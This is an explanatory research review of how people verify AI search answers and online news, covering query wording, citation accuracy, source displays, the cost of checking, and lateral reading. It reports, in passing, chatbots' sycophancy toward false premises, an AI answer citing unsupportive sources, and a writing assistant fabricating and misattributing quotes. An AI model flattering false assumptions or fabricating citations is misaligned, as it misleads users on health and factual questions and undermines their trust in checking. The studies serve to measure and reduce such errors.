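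Searching also increased belief in true articles, which matters for discernment. Subtracting one column from the other suggests that discernment rose by 1.5 points in the first study and 4.3 in the fifth, and fell by 2 to 5 points in the other three. Aslett and colleagues did not test these differences, and some may be due to chance. Together, the five studies suggest that searching made people more likely to believe what they looked up, but not consistently better at telling true from false.

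The fifth study offers some evidence about the cause, because participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. The team used reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites, and counted sites scoring below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got a noticeable share of unreliable results, but not among people whose results came only from highly rated sites. This comparison was not randomised, since people's choice of search words helped determine which results they got.

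The clearest risk was copying text from the false article into the query. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because a copied headline tends to bring back the article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy copied more often.

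One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Including the headline's word "engineered" in a search could lead people into a data void. Among searches about that article, 63% of those containing "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered".

The experiments are a limited guide to everyday checking. Participants didn't choose which stories to look up, and they received brief instructions to search rather than training in a method such as lateral reading. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately, and all five studies predate AI overviews. Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos' content at 2.2 on average before an internet search and 1.9 after it. However,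 they had doubted the videos from the start, which may have shaped their searches.

### Measuring how much a query copies

Few people paste in a whole headline, so researchers need a measure of partial copying. Jaccard overlap divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words that appear in either of them. If Q is the set of words in the query and H the set of words in the headline, then:

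J(Q, H) = |Q ∩ H| / |Q ∪ H|

The result is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use exactly the same words. The invented headline "Doctors stunned as magnesium cures insomnia overnight" has seven words. The first query below copies from it, and the second is the question the woman with the blood pressure tablets typed.

| Query | Shared words | Words in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
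| doctors stunned magnesium cures insomnia | 5 | 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| does magnesium help you sleep | 1 | 11 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

Elsweiler, Ateia and colleagues used this measure in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) to reanalyse the search logs from the fifth experiment by Aslett and colleagues. They examined 765 queries about misleading articles, 411 from people who later identified the article as false and 354 from people who ended up believing it. The believers' queries shared more words with the headline, and the overlap stayed high as they searched. Among people who identified the article as false, the overlap started lower and fell with each new query.

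Successful searches also contained more queries on average (1.82 against 1.53), and their results had a higher average NewsGuard score (87.3 against 82.9). Later queries tended to return better-rated sites than earlier ones, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

Even the people who were fooled got results with an average score far above the cut-off of 60. One confirming page among several reputable ones may be enough to persuade someone. The average may also overstate the quality of the results, because only about 30% of the pages had a score. None of this shows that using different words made people judge better. Someone who already doubts an article may, because of that doubt, write a more independent query, search again and reject the article. The logs don't show what people clicked.

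### Simulated searches

Elsweiler and colleagues then compared ways of writing a query by using Llama 3, a language model, to simulate searchers working from 17 of the false articles. The model wrote its first query from the headline alone, from the headline and first paragraph, or from the full text. It then wrote up to four more queries, for which it received the titles and snippets of the ten results. In half of the variants, it also received the opening paragraphs of the top two pages.

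First queries based on the headline and first paragraph returned sites with an average score of 95.3, compared with 94.1 for the full text. The full text may have produced worse queries because the most distinctive phrases in a false article appear in later paragraphs. After a first query based on the full text, examining the top two pages also did slightly worse than using the results page alone (94.2 against 94.9), probably because a poor query puts poor pages at the top. In all variants, better-rated sites tended to appear lower among the ten results.

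These differences were statistically significant but very small, and by the fifth query the approaches performed almost equally well. The articles were also more than two years old. Many of the false pages that once surrounded them had probably disappeared or dropped in the rankings, so the simulation couldn't reproduce the data void that a reader would face on the day of publication.

Starting from the headline worked well for the model, even though copied headlines had done badly with real people, because the model mostly paraphrased the headline. Its queries had an average overlap with the headline of only 0.08 to 0.12, about the same as the magnesium question in the user's own words. A person who follows the same advice might copy the headline instead.

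### Tips for writing better queries

Designers tried to improve people's queries long before chatbots. Elsweiler describes work by Yamamoto and Yamamoto on query priming, in which suggestions and auto-completion encourage people to search more carefully and look for evidence. The effect varied with people's education. Harvey and colleagues showed people examples of effective queries and gave them immediate feedback on their own queries, which then improved. Bateman and colleagues built a "search dashboard" that compared people's habits with those of experts. Over five weeks, its users began to write longer queries and click more deliberately. Unlike a fixed tip, the feedback and the dashboard both gave people information about their own performance.

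Elsweiler and colleagues tested fixed tips by giving each of 200 Americans one of four false news articles, all only a few days old, and a search page to check it with. Four groups saw a tip in the corner of the page, and a fifth saw none. Each tip said that people who behaved in a certain way had been far more successful at detecting fake news in an earlier study. The researchers had preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) one hypothesis, that people who saw a tip would get results with higher NewsGuard scores.

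| Tip | Average score of results | Queries per person | Identified the false article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 1.27 | 60.0% |
| Read the first paragraph | 90.3 | 1.47 | 57.1% |
| Use your own words | 90.8 | 1.37 | 55.1% |
| Submit several queries | 91.3 | 1.42 | 51.3% |
| Read all the results | 91.9 | 1.47 | 77.8% |

The scores hardly differed (p = .931), so the trial did not support the hypothesis. The tips barely changed what people did. Even participants advised to submit several queries averaged fewer than one and a half. This may be because many participants felt sure they could already recognise fake news.

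The 77.8% success rate at spotting the false article in the group told to read all the results is a lead worth following up in a larger trial that includes true articles, but it doesn't show that the tip works. Elsweiler and colleagues did not test this result, because it wasn't part of their preregistered analysis. With about 40 people in each group, the 18-point gap between this group and the group given no tip has a rough 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of no tip to 38 points in favour of the tip. The gap is also the largest of four, and the other three tips all did worse than no tip, which is the kind of scatter that chance produces in small groups. Every article was false, so the trial couldn't measure how well people tell true articles from false ones.

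There is also some evidence that reading more results isn't always better. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) simulated two kinds of searcher on 150 yes-or-no health questions. One stopped at the first page that gave a clear answer, while the other collected three answers and went with the majority. The first did about as well or better while reading less than half as much. However, stopping early is safer for health questions with settled answers, which reliable pages already cover, than for fresh rumours.

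### Leading questions

A query can avoid a headline's exact words and still be slanted toward the same conclusion. "Magnesium miracle insomnia cure" has an overlap of 0.22 with the invented headline, but it is unlikely to return evidence against the supplement.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the narrow search effect, people choose search terms that fit what they already believe, and systems designed for relevance return material that fits those terms. As a result, people can search in good faith and come away with the same opinion.

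The evidence that people's queries lean toward what they already believe is consistent but modest. When people wrote queries on six topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, raters judged that 9% to 34% of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic. Belief and query slant correlated at 0.13 to 0.24, so belief accounted for less than 6% of the variation in slant. The correlation was higher (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed.

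The second part is stronger. The researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same balanced results under different search terms and their beliefs did not differ, so the phrases themselves weren't responsible. In another experiment, Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

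Chatbot answers had a similar effect. People who read ChatGPT's answers to opposite prompts about gas prices, crime or nuclear energy came away with views about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers ended by acknowledging the other side.

Chat adds a further risk because a full question can assume something false, as in "Why does magnesium cure insomnia?" A chatbot may correct the assumption or explain a cure that doesn't exist. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users "sycophancy". Leung and Urminsky did not isolate sycophancy, since even an accurate list of caffeine's benefits can leave a lopsided impression. They also used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so current chatbots may respond differently.

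Asking users to correct the slant themselves helped only a little. People who ran a second search changed their minds no more than people who searched only once. In another study, some people first considered how the opposite search term might have affected their beliefs. This cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Changing the system worked better. Leung and Urminsky built two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives. People who asked the broader version how age affects mental abilities came away with more positive views, and found its answers just as useful and relevant. Broader answers can therefore shift beliefs, but the study did not test whether the new beliefs were more accurate. A broad answer is probably an improvement when a question has evidence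 on both sides, but Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that it could introduce people to new misinformation when they ask about a false claim.

### What a prompt leaves out

Wording can also matter when the question doesn't lean either way. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put their health questions to seven language models alone, with a "non-expert" context and with an "expert" context. On one set of 50 questions, ChatGPT answered 38 correctly without context and 45 with the expert context. An older model, text-davinci-002, got 38 without context but only 24 with the non-expert context. GPT-4 got 43 or 44 in each case. This suggests that better models depend less on such framing, at least for yes-or-no questions.

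Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) examined what chatbots told people about screening for breast and prostate cancer in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*. They scored each answer against standards for informed decisions, such as whether it gave numbers for both benefits and harms and described the quality of the evidence. Their prompts ranged from poorly informed ones, which might ask about the "advantage" of a test, to highly informed ones, which asked about its absolute effect, meaning how many people out of a given number it helps.

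Better-informed prompts produced much better answers in a set of 2,160 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat. But people have to know what an absolute effect is before they can ask for one, so those who most need a complete answer are the least likely to request it. When 300 members of the public wrote their own prompts, the typical prompt was seven words long. Those who had no help received answers that met only 13% to 17% of the standards, depending on the scoring method. The task lowered these scores somewhat because it asked people to find out about screening in general, while much of the scoring concerned particular tests.

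Rebitschek and colleagues showed half of their participants a short tip, the "OARS rule", which told them to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were to happen. The tip improved the answers from all three chatbots and accounted for about 4% to 5% of the variation in quality, but the answers remained well below the standard. The study had about 150 people in each condition, compared with about 40 in the trial of search tips, so it could detect a smaller effect. The OARS rule also tells people what content to add, whereas "use your own words" leaves them to work out which words would be better. The study measured the quality of the answers but not what people learned from them, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

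A system could instead fill in what the user leaves out. Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Bing sometimes did this with leading queries, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the narrow search effect still appeared when they tested Bing on caffeine. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest building the OARS rule into chatbots' hidden instructions, which would help people who ignore tips, but warn that full automation could make users less aware of the judgements involved in their own care. Showing the rewritten question beside the answer would keep some of that awareness, since users could see what they had failed to ask.

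Clarifying questions ask for information that only the user has. A rewritten query can add "risks" to a question about magnesium, but the system has no information about the woman's blood pressure tablets unless she mentions them. Asking "Do you take any other medicines?" would bring that fact into the search and show her that it matters. Elsweiler's searches are imagined, so they don't show how often people would answer such questions or whether they would later volunteer these details unprompted.

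## Checking an answer against its citations

The most direct way for a reader to check an AI search system's answer is to open a cited page and see whether it supports the statement beside it. This works only if the system cites pages that support its statements, and if readers open them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers measure the quality of an answer's citations with two ratios. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

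Suppose an AI answer about magnesium and sleep contains ten statements and eight citations:

| Statements | Citations | Does the cited page support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | One each | Yes |
| 7 | One | No, the page is about muscle cramps |
| 8 | One | No, the page reports a trial in older adults, but the statement is about everyone |
| 9 and 10 | None | No page to check |

Six of the ten statements have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Six of the eight citations support their statement, so citation precision is 75%. If the system had cited a page only for the first statement, the gap would be much wider, with precision at 100% and recall at 10%. Low recall often leaves the reader with no source to open, and low precision means she opens pages that don't support the statement.

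Neither ratio measures whether the answer is true, because an uncited statement can be correct and a page can support a false statement. Both ratios can also reach 100% for an answer that leaves out the warning about blood pressure tablets, since they cover only the statements the answer contains. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people with technical expertise to try Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. Nineteen complained of similar omissions, saying the system had picked out only the parts of a source that suited the question. All 21 complained of citations that did not match the statement.

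In the best-known measurement of the two ratios, from 2023, Stanford graduate student Nelson Liu and colleagues had crowd workers judge responses from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. Citation recall averaged about 50% and citation precision about 75%, according to *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The systems did fairly well when they could copy from a page and struggled when they had to combine several. The statements that seemed most fluent and useful were also less likely to be supported, so fluency was a poor guide to which statements needed checking.

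Language models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower task in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*. They built a writing assistant that quoted from 162 documents about climate storytelling. Their software compared 1,340 generated quotes with the documents and found a poor or partial match for 84. The team checked those 84 by hand and confirmed that 79 were wrong (37 fabricated, 36 misattributed and 6 paraphrased), so at least 5.9% of all the quotes were faulty. This isn't evidence that precision has risen from 75% to 94%, because the team did not review the quotes that had matched well, and copying a sentence exactly is easier than summarising it faithfully.

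The length of a source list can mislead as well. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, Perplexity showed participants an average of 5 sources per answer but cited only 2.6 of them. In one case it retrieved eight sources, many of them duplicates, and gave the duplicates different citation numbers.

### How often people open the sources

In the same study, people clicked an average of 0.76 citations with Copilot, 1.07 with YouChat and 1.29 with Perplexity, compared with 3.80 links on Google. The gap overstates how much checking people gave up, because an ordinary results page has more links to choose from and people have to open one to get a full answer. But the researchers also encouraged participants to click, so people probably open even fewer citations in everyday use.

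People also opened fewer citations when a question fitted their existing views. Venkit and colleagues asked participants for their views on debates such as whether zoos should exist, then had them ask questions that supported or opposed those views. Participants clicked an average of 0.48 citations when the question supported their view and 1.72 when it opposed it. This makes the problem of leading questions worse, because someone who asks why magnesium is good for sleep tends to get favourable material and is then less likely to check its sources.

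Larger experiments found similarly little clicking. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 Americans to discuss a policy question with an AI search assistant for at least four turns and write a short essay about it. Most participants never opened a source, and the average number of sources clicked per session ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, depending on how the interface displayed them.

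The follow-up experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) had 372 participants and required every essay to cite at least four different sources. In one group, writers included an average of 5.4 citations per essay but opened a source only 1.2 times. They must have taken most of their citations from pages they had seen only as a title and a snippet. A reader would see a well-referenced argument, although the writer had not established that the references supported it, and the AI may not have either.

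### Trust in answers with bad citations

People trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, even if some of them don't work. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in spring 2024 with 4,927 Americans. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same text, but the researchers randomly varied what came with it. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

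Li and Aral found that adding clickable references to AI answers raised trust by 0.09 points. In some answers, they had replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, which could easily be chance. People spent about six seconds longer on each page when it had references, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

The effect is small, and the test with bad links was mild. It changed only one link per answer and left the text the same, so the answers were no less accurate. People who kept trusting them were not necessarily wrong about their content.

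An error that the researchers had not planted is more worrying. Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation included raising government spending and cutting tax rates, which are ways to fight deflation. One of its citations was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised readers' average trust in this answer too, even though the article's title could have alerted them to the mistake.

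### Why people check, postpone or skip

Experiments with assigned topics reveal little about why people skip checks in their own work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers as they used chatbots for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The researchers thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions about what they had done.

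Many participants weighed the effort of checking against the possible benefit. One noticed that a summary named the model GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, but let it pass because the difference didn't affect the task. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, which mattered a great deal to the work. In all, six participants reported accepting inaccuracies without checking further.

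Six participants put off checking until they needed to use the information in something like a paper or thesis. This is a sensible way to save time, since much of what a researcher reads never reaches the final draft. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who delay the check may never do it, and that an unchecked claim can influence which papers they read next. Most people who use AI search have no final draft to prompt them to check, and the woman asking about magnesium will probably just decide whether to buy the tablets.

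Prior knowledge often prompted participants to check an answer. They became suspicious when it contradicted something they knew or merged two items that the original paper had kept separate. People new to a subject had fewer such cues. One of them admitted accepting answers that sounded plausible, although others said they took more care with unfamiliar topics. A successful check could also lead someone to stop checking. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotes, looked up a new one, found its two halves in the source, and did not check the next two quotes.

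Chatbots also created what the study calls an "illusion of relevance" by restating the user's question in the opening paragraph and listing sources with titles that seemed to fit it. Some participants discovered only after opening a paper that it didn't address their question. They then reread their prompts, assuming they had made the mistake.

Even people who wanted to check an answer had trouble finding the right passage. One person searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's answer, and got no results until they removed the word "theory". A citation that opens at the top of a forty-page document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 14 of the 21 participants said verifying answers was extra work, and one would rather have gone straight to the website.

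Both studies are small, and their participants have far more practice judging sources than the general public. The studies are better evidence of why people skip checks than of how common each reason is. People thinking aloud also don't report decisions they make without noticing, so the 16 researchers probably skipped more checks than the study recorded.

### Four ways to display a source

Designers can show part of a source to people who won't open it. He and Liu compared four displays in both of their experiments. Each showed the same details (a title, a website name and a snippet of text) but put them in a different place. The table describes the displays and gives averages per person from the 2026 experiment, in which participants saw about 26 citations each.

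| Display | Where the details appear | Hovers over source cards | Sources opened | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a pop-up when the pointer rests on a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the sentence that cites the source | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

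People opened the most sources when the citation details were hardest to see. With the collapsible list, opening the page was often the easiest way to find out what a citation was. A hover card showed this immediately, so people had less reason to open the source. If the card's snippet contains the sentence that supports the claim, the reader can make a quick and adequate check there, but if it contains only the opening of the page, she learns little more than the topic.

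People hovered over the footer and sidebar far more, but this is weak evidence that they read the cards, because the pointer often crosses a large card on its way to something else.

The displays also changed how people worked sources into their writing. After adding a citation, people with hover cards went straight back to writing 39% of the time, more often than people with the other displays. After a writing action, people with the sidebar looked at a source next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. The footer group added far fewer citations after the fourth message, perhaps because the earlier sources had scrolled out of view.

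He and Liu then had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar was associated with lower scores when the assistant had shown few citations and higher scores when it had shown many. In the published coefficients, the sidebar starts 0.36 points behind and gains 0.02 points per citation, so the two displays would score equally at roughly 0.36 / 0.02 = 18 citations. For synthesising several sources, the same calculation gives 1.53 / 0.07 = 22. The average participant saw slightly more than 22 citations, which suggests a small benefit in a typical session and a larger one in a long session.

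Participants did not seem to notice this benefit. By the same method, they rated the sidebar as less useful than the collapsible list until they had seen about 35 citations. A company that chose between the two based on users' ratings might therefore drop the one that led to better essays. In the hover card group, essays scored better on judging the strength of evidence as citations increased, but reported workload also rose.

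These results have some limitations. The researchers randomly assigned the display but not the number of citations, which depended partly on how much people asked and what they asked about. The essays averaged only about 125 words, and no human graded them. Everyone had to watch a video on how to use their display before starting, which an ordinary search user would not do.

In the 2025 experiment, people who had the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were researching, such as that the US government should provide universal health care, than people who saw no sources. A display meant to encourage scrutiny may therefore make an answer more convincing. However, this result is one of 72 coefficients that He and Liu report, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

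Neither experiment included deliberately planted errors, so the experiments can show that a display changed what people looked at and how they wrote, but not that it helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

### Full text, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people caught errors in AI answers. They used AI to extract details, such as a study's location or main finding, from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each of 162 participants judged 15 of these answers. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked them against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. The third saw an explanation from a language model and could not open the article.

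The groups had similar overall accuracy, at 86% with the full article, 83% with the passages and 81% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But this similarity hides a large difference in the kind of mistake people made. Accuracy counts correct answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts correct answers accepted plus wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, then:

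accuracy − acceptance = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*) = 0.3(2*d* − 1)

People with the full article accepted 71.5% of answers and judged 85.7% correctly. The difference of 0.142 gives *d* = 0.74. The table shows the same calculation for all three groups.

| What people checked against | Seconds per judgement | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 65 points |
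| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 65 points |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 39 points |

People shown passages told correct answers from incorrect ones as well as people shown the whole article, and they took about a quarter less time. They were also more inclined to reject answers, perhaps because they treated a claim as wrong when they couldn't find it in the three paragraphs. People shown the AI explanation missed most of the errors. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or passages.

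The explanation group had a particularly poor checker. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would "check the answer", but they had prompted the model to justify each answer, and it sometimes justified wrong ones. A model that looked for faults might have done much better. The comparison is still relevant to search because people often ask a chatbot whether its answer is right or paste the answer into another chatbot, as some of the 16 academic researchers did. This gives them a second opinion but doesn't show them the evidence.

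Passages may not be enough to check complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, people did best with the full article, although the difference between the article and the passages was not statistically significant. Text that qualifies a summary can be anywhere in a document, and a search for matching words can easily miss it.

More material doesn't always help people check an answer. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) had 15 students judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first alone and then beside ten Google results. With the search results, students took twice as long per question (82 seconds, up from 39). They recognised more of the correct answers but rejected fewer of the wrong ones, about 0.5 on average instead of 1. The set had only two wrong answers, so this is weak evidence.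 One of them described tremor as common in Alzheimer's disease. No students rejected it at first, and only three did with the search results. Those results linked tremor to Parkinson's disease but didn't say it was uncommon in Alzheimer's, and pages seldom deny a claim their writers had no reason to consider.

### Software that checks claims

Some systems do part of the checking themselves. Google gave its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, a double-check feature that searches the web for each statement and colours it green if it finds similar content, or orange if it finds different content or nothing relevant. Green does not prove that a statement is true, because many websites may repeat the same false claim.

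Few people may use such a feature if they have to switch it on. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed only two Gemini users, but neither used it.

In their experiment, Li and Aral imitated the colours by adding them to AI answers by hand. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points. They conclude in their abstract that it does so whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the highlighted answers in the experiment had either both colours or only orange, never only green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange, so that version accounts for most of the drop. The researchers had put orange on claims where they had found conflicting evidence, so some loss of trust was appropriate. People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, which suggests that they took the colours as a verdict instead of a reason to investigate.

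Colours had the opposite effect on trust in a writing assistant built by Xu and colleagues. The assistant underlined each quote in green, yellow or red according to how well it matched the source, and clicking the underline opened the document at that quote. Twenty-six creative professionals developed story ideas for 20 minutes with this version and 20 minutes with one that had only numbered citations. They trusted the coloured version more (5.1 against 4.6 out of 7). The two studies' results would be consistent if trust depends on the mix of colours people see, since about 94% of the quotes in the writing assistant matched well, but neither study tested this.

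Hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, mostly because of the underlines, which the other version didn't have. People hovered over each doubtful quote about four times as often as over each well-matched one, which is better evidence than the total and shows that the colours directed their attention. The number of sources they opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which was not statistically significant. The study didn't record whether people removed the faulty quotes from their work, which would matter most to a reader of the finished script.

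### When a check is worth making

The people who skipped checks because they weren't worth the trouble were making a rough calculation, which can be written out. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is wrong, *c* the chance that a check will catch the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 70% of errors, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking an answer then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 60 = 2.1 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the check takes less time than that.

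Poor citations reduce this saving. If a cited page doesn't support the statement, the reader still can't tell whether the statement is false or just has the wrong citation. She then has to search again, which raises *k*, or give up, which lowers *c*.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reader who wrongly rejects a correct answer loses time looking for another. If *f* is the share of correct answers she rejects and *F* is the cost of each false alarm, the net gain from a check is:

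*p* × *c* × *L* − *k* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

The table puts the times and rates from the experiment by Irons and colleagues into this formula. It assumes that 5% of answers are wrong and that a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

| What people check against | Net gain if a missed error costs 1 hour | Net gain if it costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Three passages | 0.4 minutes | 22 minutes |
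| AI explanation | 0.6 minutes | 12 minutes |

When little is at stake, the three methods are about equally worthwhile, because the AI explanation saves time and causes few false alarms, which offsets the errors people miss. When a mistake has serious consequences, catching it matters much more than saving 20 seconds, so the two methods that show the source's own words are far better. An interface could reasonably offer a quick AI explanation for a question about a film and the original passage for one about medicines.

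These gains would probably be smaller in everyday searches. Participants were told to judge every answer, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, and the source was one click away. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the material provided.

### As errors become rarer

Better systems reduce *p*, and the time worth spending on a check falls in proportion. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the 2.1 minutes in the first example fall to 25 seconds. At that error rate, if a missed error wastes an hour, all three methods in the table would take more time, including time spent on false alarms, than they would save.

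People may also become less likely to catch an error. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found them all correct is likely to read the next source less carefully, like the researcher who stopped checking quotes after confirming one. If the error rate and the catch rate both halve, a check is a quarter as likely to find an error. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Systems that make fewer mistakes could therefore leave people less able to deal with the ones that still occur.

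But the error rate for a particular kind of question can be very different from the average. The 2023 systems did worse when they had to combine sources than when they could copy from one, and a system that is right 99% of the time overall could still be wrong much more often about rare drug interactions. Users can't see the error rate for their own question, but they usually have a better idea of how much an error would matter. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets would consider a harmful interaction as bad as losing 100 hours, then even at an error rate of 0.5% a check is worth up to 0.005 × 0.7 × 6,000 = 21 minutes. Of the ten statements in the answer, she only needs to check the one about whether magnesium is safe with her medicine.

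Designers can also make checking easier by taking readers straight to the supporting sentence. Checking can then be worthwhile even when errors are too rare to justify opening and searching a whole document. The interface needs to show enough of the surrounding text for readers to see who took part in a trial and what exceptions the author made. Reading the passage can be useful even when the answer is correct, because it may include a detail that the summary left out.

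When a cited passage matches the statement perfectly, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the source. If the passage comes from a shop that sells magnesium, the match confirms only what the shop claims.

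## Finding out who is behind a source

A website is a poor source of information about who is behind it and what they stand to gain, so professional fact-checkers look for that information elsewhere. People who use AI search rarely do this, partly because the system has already chosen the sources for them.

### Why fact-checkers leave a page early

Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared the websites of two American organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College argued that programmes to reduce the bullying of LGBT pupils amount to special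 treatment.

The fact-checkers easily worked out what the College stood for. Most of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the College's. Many of the historians judged the sites by fonts and footnotes, according to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, a review of Wineburg's later book. Scholarly publishing has several safeguards against dishonest citation, and the historians seem to have placed the same trust in a website that had none of them.

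The fact-checkers spent little time on an unfamiliar site before opening new tabs to see what others said about it. Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (2017) reports that they "read less but learn more". Leaving early works because a site's owner controls everything on it and can easily add a logo or a list of references.

Suppose 80 of every 100 websites on a subject are honest and 20 are fronts for an industry. If 90% of the honest sites and 80% of the fronts have footnotes, seeing footnotes raises the chance that a site is honest from 80% to only 82% (72 of 88 sites). Now suppose a quick search turns up reports of hidden funding for 60% of the fronts, and false reports of it for 2% of the honest sites. A site with such a report has an 88% chance of being a front (12 of 13.6).

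The method works only if someone else has written about the source. A search for a new or obscure shop may return only the shop's own pages, which is a small data void. Fact-checkers also know many publications, so they can judge a page of search results faster than a beginner. The study included only ten fact-checkers, so it is better evidence of how experts work than of how well others would do by copying them, which classroom trials have since tested.

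### Where checklists go wrong

Many college librarians have taught students to evaluate websites with a checklist. The best known is the CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. These lists often include advice that librarians first wrote for print, where a publisher had usually done some checking.

The education magazine Phi Delta Kappan gives the example of minimumwage.com, which students might find while researching whether to raise the minimum wage. The site looks like a research institute's, with a sleek layout and pages headed "Research" and "Media". The group behind it gets its money from a Washington public relations firm that works for the food and beverage industry, which opposes raising the minimum wage. Students who stayed on the site and used a checklist would probably find the material recent and relevant, but they would have only the group's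 own account of its purpose. If they searched for the group instead, they might find articles in Salon or the New York Times that explain its ties to the industry.

Checklists can also make people reject good sources. Education Week's *Students (and Many Adults) Can't Tell Fact From Fiction Online* (2022) describes a plain-looking site about the war in Ukraine that students might dismiss for its dot-com address, even though an authoritative organisation runs it and an expert wrote it.

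Some indirect evidence from AI search suggests that the features of a page are a poor guide to its accuracy. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used software to score the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for 3,611 health questions. One set of criteria, from the medical journal JAMA, gives credit for named authors, references, dates and disclosure of interests. Overviews that cited pages scoring higher on these criteria did very slightly worse against standards written by physicians (a correlation of −0.05). Scores on a second set, which rewards medical or institutional authority, had a weak positive correlation with performance against the same standards (0.10). The physicians' standards applied to Google's answers and not to the pages, so an accurate page could still have led to a poor answer.

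### Judging sources that a chatbot has chosen

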